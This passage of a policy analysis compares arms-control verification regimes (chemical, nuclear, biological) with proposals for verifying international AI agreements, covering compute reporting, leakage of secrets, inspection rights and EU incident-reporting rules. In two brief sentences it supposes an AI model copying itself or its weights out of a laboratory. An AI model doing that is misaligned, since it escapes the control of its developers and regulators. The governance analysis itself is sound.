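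Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in some of the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the threat to his security, Saddam would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the war would not have happened. This seems too confident, because they also report that he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Still, the case shows that a state can have a serious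 reason to refuse inspections even when it is not currently breaking the rules.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory for civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked such a limit. The Allies had already carried out similar inspections successfully in defeated Germany. Britain would not accept them at home, partly because France might discover that Britain was too weak to honour its guarantee against a German attack.

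The superpowers reconciled verification with secrecy in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Negotiators later settled for access to one production plant and a sensor at its exit, which could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but Washington judged the remaining risk acceptable. Such arrangements have since lapsed. New START, the last binding agreement on transparency between the American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*.

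The three cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered. It is less certain that the trade-off explains most failures, because Gallagher argues that domestic opponents also played a part. Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents have influence only because intrusive inspections really are risky.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

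Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies and 29 episodes of arms control to find which technologies make the trade-off between verification and secrecy worst. They judged how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

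| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft: treaties that rely on states' own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

They call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". The only treaty they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system. Anti-satellite weapons show how talks fail in this zone. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American negotiators insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. The Reagan administration later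 told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that disclosing information about its space systems could create an unacceptable risk.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too, because any difference between a civilian and a military system may lie deep in its code, and both the armed forces and industry are adopting AI widely. Their data set leaves out technologies that merely improve other weapons, so this forecast goes beyond their evidence. The forecast is also about military applications, and a limit on training compute may be easier to check. Daley places large training clusters between missiles and biotechnology. The clusters are conspicuous industrial sites that depend on chips from a few suppliers, but a single cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

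States can also change how easy an activity is to recognise. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missile launchers in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles' move into underground silos, which meant they no longer looked like civilian space rockets on launch pads. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to verify by physically separating it from other work. Scher and colleagues include such a rule in their draft, under which parties should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers.

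Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour when states can't verify limits on a capability. Observers would then look for the effects of an attack and wouldn't have to inspect the system that caused it. But states can respond only after the damage is done, which could be too late with a model that might copy itself out of a laboratory.

### How harmless figures give away secrets

A party can also lose a secret without disclosing it, because others can work it out from information that somebody disclosed for another purpose. This is called *collateral inference*. Suppose a developer reports the total time its chips spend on training each month, and the figures from January to June are 3.1, 3.0, 11.8, 12.0, 11.9 and 3.2 million chip-hours.

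A rival can see that the developer normally uses about 3.1 million chip-hours a month for small experiments, and that a large run probably lasted from around the start of March to around the end of May. The run took roughly 26.4 million chip-hours, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% utilisation, as in the earlier example. If the developer released its previous model four months after a similar peak, the rival can expect the next one around the end of September. Daley warns that an analyst could learn still more by combining such figures with electricity use, hiring and chip shipments.

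The developer could instead report one total for the half-year, 45 million chip-hours, which hides the schedule. At 40% utilisation this equals 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer would have stayed below a limit of 10²⁶ even if every hour had gone into one model. But a cautious checker might assume 65% utilisation, which would put the total slightly above 10²⁶. The checker would then have to ask for the true utilisation, which the developer least wants to reveal. A half-yearly report would also be useless to parties who want to detect a forbidden run within 60 days.

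Daley proposes a requirement he calls *filterability*. The monitoring system itself should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they do not need. The inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to state what else each mechanism can reveal, and test what leaks when somebody asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. They would also limit how long anyone keeps the records, since future software may extract more from them.

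The idea builds on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control over information. A host can decide where a human inspector goes but cannot control where she looks, and confiscating her notes does not show what she remembers. A fixed camera with a known resolution is easier to control. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) applies a related idea to commercial services that process users' data in a sealed area of a chip. Users could inspect each disclosure and verify that the provider's records of disclosures are complete and unaltered. That protects a customer from a company, which is much easier than protecting one state from another. Daley himself says it is conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing can be filterable against a hostile state. No filter can control what a state's intelligence services work out from other sources.

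### Whether better monitoring can prevent agreement

Daley also claims that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach. He describes a loop in which the inspected state fears what new software could infer, so it restricts its data. The other side then becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a new monitoring tool can make agreement easier or harder, depending on whether it adds more to detection or to espionage. Suppose the parties need a 60% chance of detecting a breach, and the inspected state can safely allow access that gives 70%, so they can agree. If new software then lets the inspecting state learn much more about military computing from every record, the safe level might fall to 50%. The deal would be lost even though the monitors had become no worse at detecting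 breaches. If the software instead needed fewer records to find breaches, the inspected state could disclose less and agreement would be easier.

The historical evidence suggests that new monitoring technology mostly helps states reach agreements. Satellites helped make the missile limits of the 1970s possible, and the factory sensor saved the 1987 treaty. Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely, because states would watch each other from orbit anyway and a treaty would not expose them further. She thinks drones could help when a state uses them on its own but could make intrusive monitoring less acceptable. Of the four technologies she examines, she considers AI the least promising, because a state cannot easily show what its algorithms will infer from the data they receive. Except for satellites, these are forecasts about tools with little or no record in treaty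 monitoring.

Daley's claim, which he presents only as a possibility, is therefore plausible for tools that need the host's consent and have no known limit on what they can infer. It is wrong as a general rule about better monitoring. Negotiators may find a simple instrument more useful than a powerful one. Vaynman notes that even outdated technology has an advantage, since both sides know what it can reveal. A meter that reports whether a training run has passed 10²⁶ operations might be easier to accept than software that analyses a data centre's full logs, even if the software would catch more cheats.

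### Three ways to hold the evidence

Proposals for AI differ mainly in who would hold the records. An international secretariat could receive them and tell governments only whether each party complied. Daley suggests a jointly governed one that would compare narrowly specified records of chip use with chip inventories and request further access if something looked wrong. If the secretariat never leaked, there would be no trade-off between verification and secrecy, because rivals would learn only whether the others had complied. It could also add up training runs across countries. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies bind their staff to confidentiality for similar reasons.

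According to Coe and Vaynman, a state may doubt that such a third party is impartial, or fear that an adversary has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection team in Iraq. An archive of every leading developer's secrets would be an obvious target for spies. Governments would also have to accept verdicts without seeing the evidence, which would be hard for a government that suspects a rival of taking a decisive lead.

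A second proposal keeps companies' data in their own countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies, modelled on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. National regulators would apply the agreed standards and deal with the developers, so foreign officials would seldom need to see a developer's code. This should reassure the countries that host the leading developers. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. States could enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

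This design relies heavily on the honesty of national authorities. A certifier could approve a national system and still miss a run that officials chose to hide. It could also miss a model built from permissible runs in several countries, as in the earlier example. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They argue that civilian rules are more urgent and easier to agree on, but a company could then avoid those rules by moving its riskiest project into a state programme. They also warn that states may try to use the monitoring organisation to obtain laboratories' technology.

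By contrast, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes furthest toward sharing information. Its technical body would give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, and the draft says that the body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. For any training run above 10²² operations, a party would have to report all the training code and data. The technical body's staff would examine the data under supervision, and their access would be logged. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and could not remove data or storage devices.

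The case for this design is that neither power is likely to trust a verdict it can't check. Each would run its own analysis, so they would be more likely to notice a mistake or cover-up by the technical body. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement will work without these two countries. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but think the danger of superintelligence justifies the risk.

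Other countries would have good reason to object. A French or Japanese developer's records would go to the two governments best placed to exploit them, while France and Japan would have no equal right to American and Chinese records. The draft allows lighter physical access at sensitive facilities and acknowledges that other parties might see such differences as unfair. Its clause on sharing everything with the two powers is also hard to reconcile with two other clauses, because it makes no exception for either. One limits inspectors to passing on what is pertinent, and the other protects whistleblowers' identities except when disclosure is strictly necessary.

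A mixture may be easier to accept. National authorities could keep the detailed records. A secretariat would receive standard figures for every large run, add them up across borders and check samples on site. Rival states would receive its findings and have the right to question them. The United States and China might still demand more access. The parties could then let both appoint analysts to the secretariat, but this would increase the risk of espionage. The table below proposes how to apply this mixture to the five classes. No existing body has such rules for AI.

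| Information | National authority | Global body | Other states | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State secrets | Officials with clearance | Answers to agreed questions; a view of sensitive items only with the host's consent | The finding on compliance | The finding, and the number of sites with restricted access |
| Trade secrets | Records needed to check a declaration | Model identifiers and compute totals; code and weights on site only, without copies | The finding on compliance | The finding on compliance |
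| Information dangerous in itself | Specialists who assess or repair the problem | Specialists with clearance | What they need to protect their own systems | A summary after the repair |
| Users' personal data | Counts; individual records only through national legal process | Counts | Nothing about individuals | Counts too large to identify anyone |
| Staff's personal data | Names of responsible managers, but not of people who report to the global body | Interview notes and informants' names, in a separate unit | Nothing about individuals | Names of those who sign declarations |

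## What weapons treaties show about inspection and secrecy

Chemical and nuclear inspectors already work under written rules about who may see what. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest parallel to an AI regime because its inspectors regularly visit private companies that are not suspected of violations. Nuclear safeguards are older and depend on measuring uranium and plutonium. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Negotiators tried to add them but failed, partly because governments and drug companies feared that inspections would expose their secrets.

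| | Chemical | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Weapons, and plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it; in many states also related research and manufacturing | Certain laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and outbreaks, in reports that nobody can enforce |
| Who inspects | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nobody |
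| How secrets stay protected | Classification levels, secrecy agreements, managed access | A duty to protect commercial secrets, viewing of sensitive designs on site, managed access | States choose what to report and who may read it |
| What went wrong | Syria hid part of its programme, and no state has ever used the strongest inspection power | Iraq ran a secret programme next to inspected buildings | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme, and talks on verification collapsed |

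### What chemical companies declare

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have industrial uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes Schedule 1 as toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but no large commercial production, and Schedule 3 chemicals are bulk industrial products. Companies also report plants that make other organic chemicals, because the same equipment might be able to produce a weapon.

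A site must declare a Schedule 2 chemical once it makes, processes or uses more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne in a year, depending on the substance. These amounts are one-tenth of the levels at which inspectors may visit, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). For Schedule 3 chemicals, the UK National Authority's guide, also titled *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), puts the threshold at 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection. Sites between the two thresholds are spared a visit but stay on record, so the OPCW can see which ones are approaching the inspection threshold.

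The inspection rules below come from UKNA's handbook for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). The 2025 counts come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of site | Inspection possible above | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit | 11 |
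| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

The 200 inspections took place in 39 countries and brought the total since 1997 to roughly 5,000. Nearly two-thirds were at the plants in the last row, which inspectors visit because of what the equipment could make. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

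On a routine visit, two to four inspectors usually hear a briefing, walk round the plant and then go through its records. They calculate a mass balance for scheduled chemicals. Suppose a plant began the year with 4 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, made 30, used 22 in its own processes, sold 9 and lost half a tonne as waste. It should have 2.5 tonnes left. If the inspectors find only one tonne, the company has to explain the missing 1.5 tonnes, and the inspectors can check invoices, delivery notes and production logs to trace it.

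Small discrepancies are common, and the company usually corrects them in its next declaration. An undeclared plant or a seriously wrong figure becomes an "issue requiring further attention". If the company lacks the records for a mass balance, or keeps inspectors out of areas they need to see, the inspectors may record an "uncertainty". UKNA says this is very rare and suggests to all other member states that the host country is not complying. Britain can also prosecute the company. A firm may therefore protect its secrets, but it harms itself and its government if it leaves the inspectors' question unanswered.

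States do not always file their declarations on time. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 states had reported on their activities in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). By the same date, 90 states with something to declare had filed for 2024, 21 of them late. Kuwait's report arrived a year after it was due. The convention has 193 members, but many have no relevant industry, and the OPCW's list does not show which of the states that didn't file owed a report. Eleven states made their position clear for 2024 by formally declaring that they had nothing to report.

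### Keeping the evidence confidential

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Each job description at the OPCW specifies which confidential information the post requires. The OPCW gives a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read files about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the annex forbids them to disclose what they learned even after that. Photographs and plans that inspectors need for only one site can stay locked up there.

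The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2019) has three levels, based on how much harm a leak could do. "Restricted" covers information whose release would harm a state, a company or the convention. "Protected" covers information whose release could do substantial damage, such as inspection reports and unpublished details of production processes. "Highly protected" covers information whose release would do serious damage, typically samples and process diagrams that inspectors see on site. Anything inspectors come across that is irrelevant to the convention normally starts at the highest level.

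Despite these labels, the OPCW routinely gives every member state the others' annual declarations, because members want to judge compliance for themselves. Under its policy, no state may use confidentiality to hide a breach or to block information that the convention requires members to receive. This is much more open than the mixture proposed above for AI, in which rival states would see only findings. It works for chemicals partly because competitors can learn little about how to run a process from its declared annual tonnage.

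Protection is weaker after a leak. The director-general can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, but the annex exempts the organisation from liability for what they disclose. A special commission considers disputes between a member state and the OPCW over breaches of confidentiality. It practises on invented cases, and in 2024 these covered conciliation and arbitration, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). The annex gives companies no right to bring a case, so a firm whose process leaked would need its government to bring one.

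Outsiders also target the OPCW, which blocked over 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign between October 2025 and March 2026. Its director-general warned that a successful attack of that kind could give intruders full control of the organisation's information systems or expose confidential files. This risk supports the earlier case for keeping model weights out of an AI secretariat's archive.

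### How a challenge inspection would work

Routine inspections go only to declared sites. The convention also lets a state that suspects another of a breach request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice inspection that can take place anywhere on the other state's territory. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the treaty text, which sets out the full procedure.

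A government that believes a neighbour is making nerve agent on a military base can request an inspection. Its request must identify the site, the provisions it thinks the neighbour has breached and the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. The neighbour has no right to refuse, even if an unrelated laboratory on the base develops missile guidance. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and the team may not include nationals of either country. The requesting government can send an observer, who may advise the inspectors and stay in touch with its embassy.

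If the host objects to the site boundary in the inspection request, it can propose a wider one and negotiate, first at the airport and then for up to 72 hours at the site. It must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their landing. Together with the 12 hours' notice, this could give the host five days to prepare.

Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Once the team reaches the perimeter, it can photograph the traffic, inspect departing lorries, and take air and soil samples from a strip outside the boundary. It may not search people or their private cars as they leave. These measures make it hard to remove a production line, but staff might still carry out a few incriminating papers.

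Inside the base, the rules of *managed access* apply. The host tells the team which rooms, documents and equipment it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. It may take papers off desks, cover the guidance equipment, log off the computers, or admit only one inspector to a room. It may also insist that the team's instruments show only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. The inspectors would then learn whether the laboratory had handled nerve agent, but not what other materials it uses.

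A treaty can also let inspectors enter a random sample of rooms. Suppose a base has 200 rooms and inspectors pick 20 at random. If 20 of the 200 rooms contain forbidden work, the inspectors have about an 89% chance of entering at least one of them. If only two rooms do, the chance falls to 19%. Random selection can therefore protect most of a site's secrets and still expose a large violation, but it would probably miss a small one.

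If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the question another way. In the example, it might lift part of the cover to show an inspector that the machine underneath has no connection to a chemical process. It might open a locked store and let her look in from the doorway, or allow a swab of the laboratory's ventilation duct. The host decides how to remove a cover, but it can't invoke national security to conceal a breach. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive method and go further only if necessary.

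The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of its return, which goes to both governments and the Executive Council. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW adopts such changes where possible but makes the final decision. The report must also assess whether the host gave inspectors enough access to do their job, so it would record if a host covered everything and offered no alternative.

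Managed access also applies to routine visits. UKNA advises companies to use it sparingly, because constantly covering items and restricting access makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. Negotiators of AI agreements should expect developers to overuse it at first, since they have had no practice in deciding which of their secrets an inspector needs to see.

### Why nobody has asked for one

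No state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, Britain and other members have held practice runs, and the Executive Council's July 2025 agenda (OPCW, 2025) included a report on whether the organisation was ready to conduct one.

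The rules suggest several reasons why governments have not used challenge inspections. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* observes that a request "insinuates suspicion", so it can harm diplomatic relations even if inspectors find nothing. The accuser must also supply the information behind its accusation, which may reveal an agent or an intercepted message. And if a guilty host uses its five days to hide evidence, the inspection may produce a clean report that helps it. These are reasonable inferences from the rules, but governments have seldom explained their restraint publicly. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, though an unused power leaves no evidence of that.

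Syria shows that routine verification can miss violations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but it was never able to verify that the declaration was complete. The OPCW later confirmed that the government had tried to mislead it and that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined. OPCW experts identified 26 issues in the Syrian declarations, 19 of which were still unresolved in March 2026. More than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, and the OPCW visited 20 locations between March 2025 and March 2026.

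Syria's new government cooperates, yet evidence has still disappeared. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the authorities to leave them in place, and both sides postponed the visit for security reasons. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The officials opened an investigation. The episode does not prove bad faith, but it shows that a delay between a tip and a visit can lead to the loss of evidence even when the host government cooperates.

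The OPCW also cannot begin such inquiries on its own initiative. After allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the director-general said that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work and had no authority to act without one. An AI body with the same restriction might have excellent inspectors but rarely be able to send them where they were needed.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

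The IAEA has 178 member states and a 35-member board, with 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). It inspects and reports, but only the UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions on a state that breaks the rules. In recent years, the IAEA has carried out about 3,000 inspections and other field visits annually, roughly 15 times the number of OPCW industry inspections.

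Its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons is a 1972 model known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. States declare their nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it, and inspectors check the accounts by counting, weighing and sampling. The basic calculation resembles the one for chemicals:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

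Accounts of nuclear material rarely balance exactly, because every measurement has an error. The IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough to make a first bomb possible. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Accounts alone can't show that nothing is missing, so inspectors at such plants also use cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

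The 1972 model safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and to ask for no more information than it needs. The agency may share specific details only with its board and with staff who need them for their work. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. This last rule is a useful precedent for AI, where inspectors would read training code on the developer's own computers.

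Iraq exposed the main weakness of the system, its focus on declared material. During the 1980s Iraq accepted regular inspections, and the IAEA found no diversion of the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre that safeguards inspectors had been visiting all along. The safeguards inspectors had been checking the declared material in the declared buildings, as their agreement required.

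The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997 and more than 140 states have since brought into force. These states also declare uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuges and other key equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. In return, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, as long as the IAEA can still do what it needs to rule out undeclared activities.

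Wider access helps only if inspectors know where to look. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and found violations. The agency also studies open scientific literature for signs of undeclared work, a practice that Scher thinks would transfer easily to published AI research.

Member states give the IAEA some of its leads from their own intelligence, and this has caused lasting disputes. In 2008 the agency confronted Iran with documents that pointed to weapons research, but could not give it copies of all of them because the governments that supplied them would not allow it. Iran called the documents forgeries. It has also accused the agency of passing information to Israel, and repeated the charge after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA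 denies this, and Iran has not published conclusive proof. Links between inspectors and spies are better documented for the separate UN team in Iraq, discussed above.

These cases show that an inspectorate must protect its sources as well as the states it inspects. The classification rules mostly overlook sources, and protecting them means that the accused cannot fully answer the evidence. An AI body would face the same problem if a government reported a hidden training run based on an intercepted message.

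### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and possessing biological weapons but leaves states to resolve suspicions by consulting each other. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built a large weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected breaches.

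The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats but would endanger confidential business information and national security. The drug industry had opposed routine visits because an inspector might learn about a valuable strain or production method. Biodefence was a concern because research on protecting people against anthrax attacks can reveal which attacks would succeed. Two months later, journalists reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which involved building and testing a replica of a Soviet germ bomb.

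The third dispute was about trade. The United States and its allies restricted exports of biological equipment through an informal group of suppliers. Several developing countries argued that states that accepted the protocol's checks should no longer face these restrictions, while the United States feared that the protocol would weaken its export controls. Secrecy was therefore only one cause of the failure, and better confidentiality rules might not have saved the talks.

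Compliance with a ban on biological weapons is also hard to verify because someone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a vial in a few days and destroy it almost as fast, so inspectors cannot usefully account for how much was made. The same equipment also makes both vaccines and weapons. American negotiators reasonably argued that visits to declared plants would give little assurance, but without visits, other states depend on intelligence and defectors.

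Since 1987 members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on certain laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. For most of that time fewer than half took part, and in recent years about half have. States can keep their reports from the public, and no official body checks whether they are true. A report can still be useful when a later disclosure contradicts it, but the reports provide little reassurance about a state that sets out to deceive.

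### What carries over to AI

Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong inspection powers have been vital to the nuclear and chemical agencies, and that the lack of them has undermined the biological treaty. But having inspectors in a country is not enough, because those in Iraq and Syria still missed much of what mattered. An AI regime that inspected only declared data centres would start with the weakness that the IAEA spent the 1990s trying to correct.

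The chemical thresholds could be adapted to AI training with little change. If inspectors could visit any training run above 10²⁶ operations, developers might have to declare runs above one-tenth of that. The 90-day run in the earlier example, at 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, would then already be declared before an extension took it over the inspection threshold.

Managed access could also settle some questions about data centres. If an intelligence agency rented 5,000 of the 20,000 chips in a cluster, inspectors might want to know whether it was training a forbidden model there. The host could hide the agency's screens and keep inspectors away from its software, but let them count the chips and trace the cables. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the agency had been there for only six months and had no fast connection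 to other chips, the inspectors could rule out a training run of that size without learning what the agency was doing.

That solution works because inspectors can check for a violation without seeing the secret. A limit on capabilities is harder to check this way because inspectors need to examine the developer's most valuable secret. Nuclear disarmament raises a similar problem. When countries dismantle warheads under inspection, the UK government (2010) expects inspectors to ask for access to highly sensitive weapon components, and wants the host to manage that access so that it reveals nothing secret. Covering the warhead would defeat the purpose of the inspection. Inspectors of AI models would likewise need tests that let them answer an agreed question without receiving the weights.

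Inspectors can't verify limits on AI models by counting copies. The OPCW could verify the destruction of 72,304 tons of declared chemical weapons because each ton destroyed reduced the stockpile, but a developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep an identical copy elsewhere. In this respect AI resembles biology more than chemistry. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a noticeable physical footprint. Inspectors can count chips, which have serial numbers, but a chip count doesn't show how many copies of a model exist.

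The chemical timetable would also be far too slow for AI. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the challenge-inspection rules forbid inspectors to search people who leave. Five days would be ample time to copy the model and delete the original. Chemical residues can last long enough that a sample from an undeclared Syrian site tested positive for a warfare agent in August 2025, months after the government responsible had fallen. Deleted software may leave no comparable trace on the chips that ran it. Investigators would depend more on backups, messages, electricity records and what staff remember, and would want the host to preserve records from the moment it received notice.

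A data centre can also change its use much faster than a factory. The closest chemical parallel is a versatile plant, which inspectors visit because of what it could make, but switching such a plant to nerve agent takes equipment, ingredients and time. A data centre operator can replace one computing job with another in minutes. Inspectors would therefore learn little about the previous month's computing from a snapshot of the chips taken during a visit, unless the host had kept the compute accounts described earlier.

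Private firms also own many chemical plants, which have been subject to inspection for almost three decades. In AI, however, only a few companies hold the important secrets. The OPCW tries to store information without identifying the plant, which is feasible when thousands of plants make similar products. If an AI body described an unnamed developer with 100,000 chips in one building, competitors could probably guess the name. AI firms might also refuse to rely on their governments in a dispute over a leak. A workable AI agreement might have to let developers bring claims themselves and provide money to compensate them, neither of which the chemical annex offers.

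Company owners may also have legal rights against inspectors. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for challenge inspections, inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter a private site. The treaty allows for such constitutional protections but still obliges the host state to grant the greatest access it can. States that joined an AI agreement would need to pass similar laws beforehand, because a court hearing during the 12 hours' notice would give a developer a reason and time to delay the inspection.

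The 2001 argument over exports could return in AI talks. A country that opened its data centres to inspectors might reasonably ask why it still could not buy the best chips, and the governments that restrict those chips might prefer no inspections to giving up the restrictions.

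## Collecting declarations and incident notices

Some AI developers already have to file reports like those a global body would need. The European Union and California require them, New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027, and the G7 countries have a voluntary scheme. But legislators wrote the binding rules for their own regulators, and none of these rules requires an office to share its information abroad.

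### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the version of July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 14 days. But a developer that plans a 90-day run knows this beforehand, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts. The Commission publishes a list of these models and can add models that developers have not reported.

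Article 55 of the Act also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities (text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

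The deadlines in days are in a separate code, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory gives the AI Office a full report on each model by the time it goes on the market. Only national security law can justify redactions. The report would be very useful to a competitor because it covers the model's safeguards and their limitations, how the developer expects to improve the model over the next six months, and discoveries that change the risks from AI, such as a more efficient architecture or a better way to spread training over several sites.

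The code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies its own weights out;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

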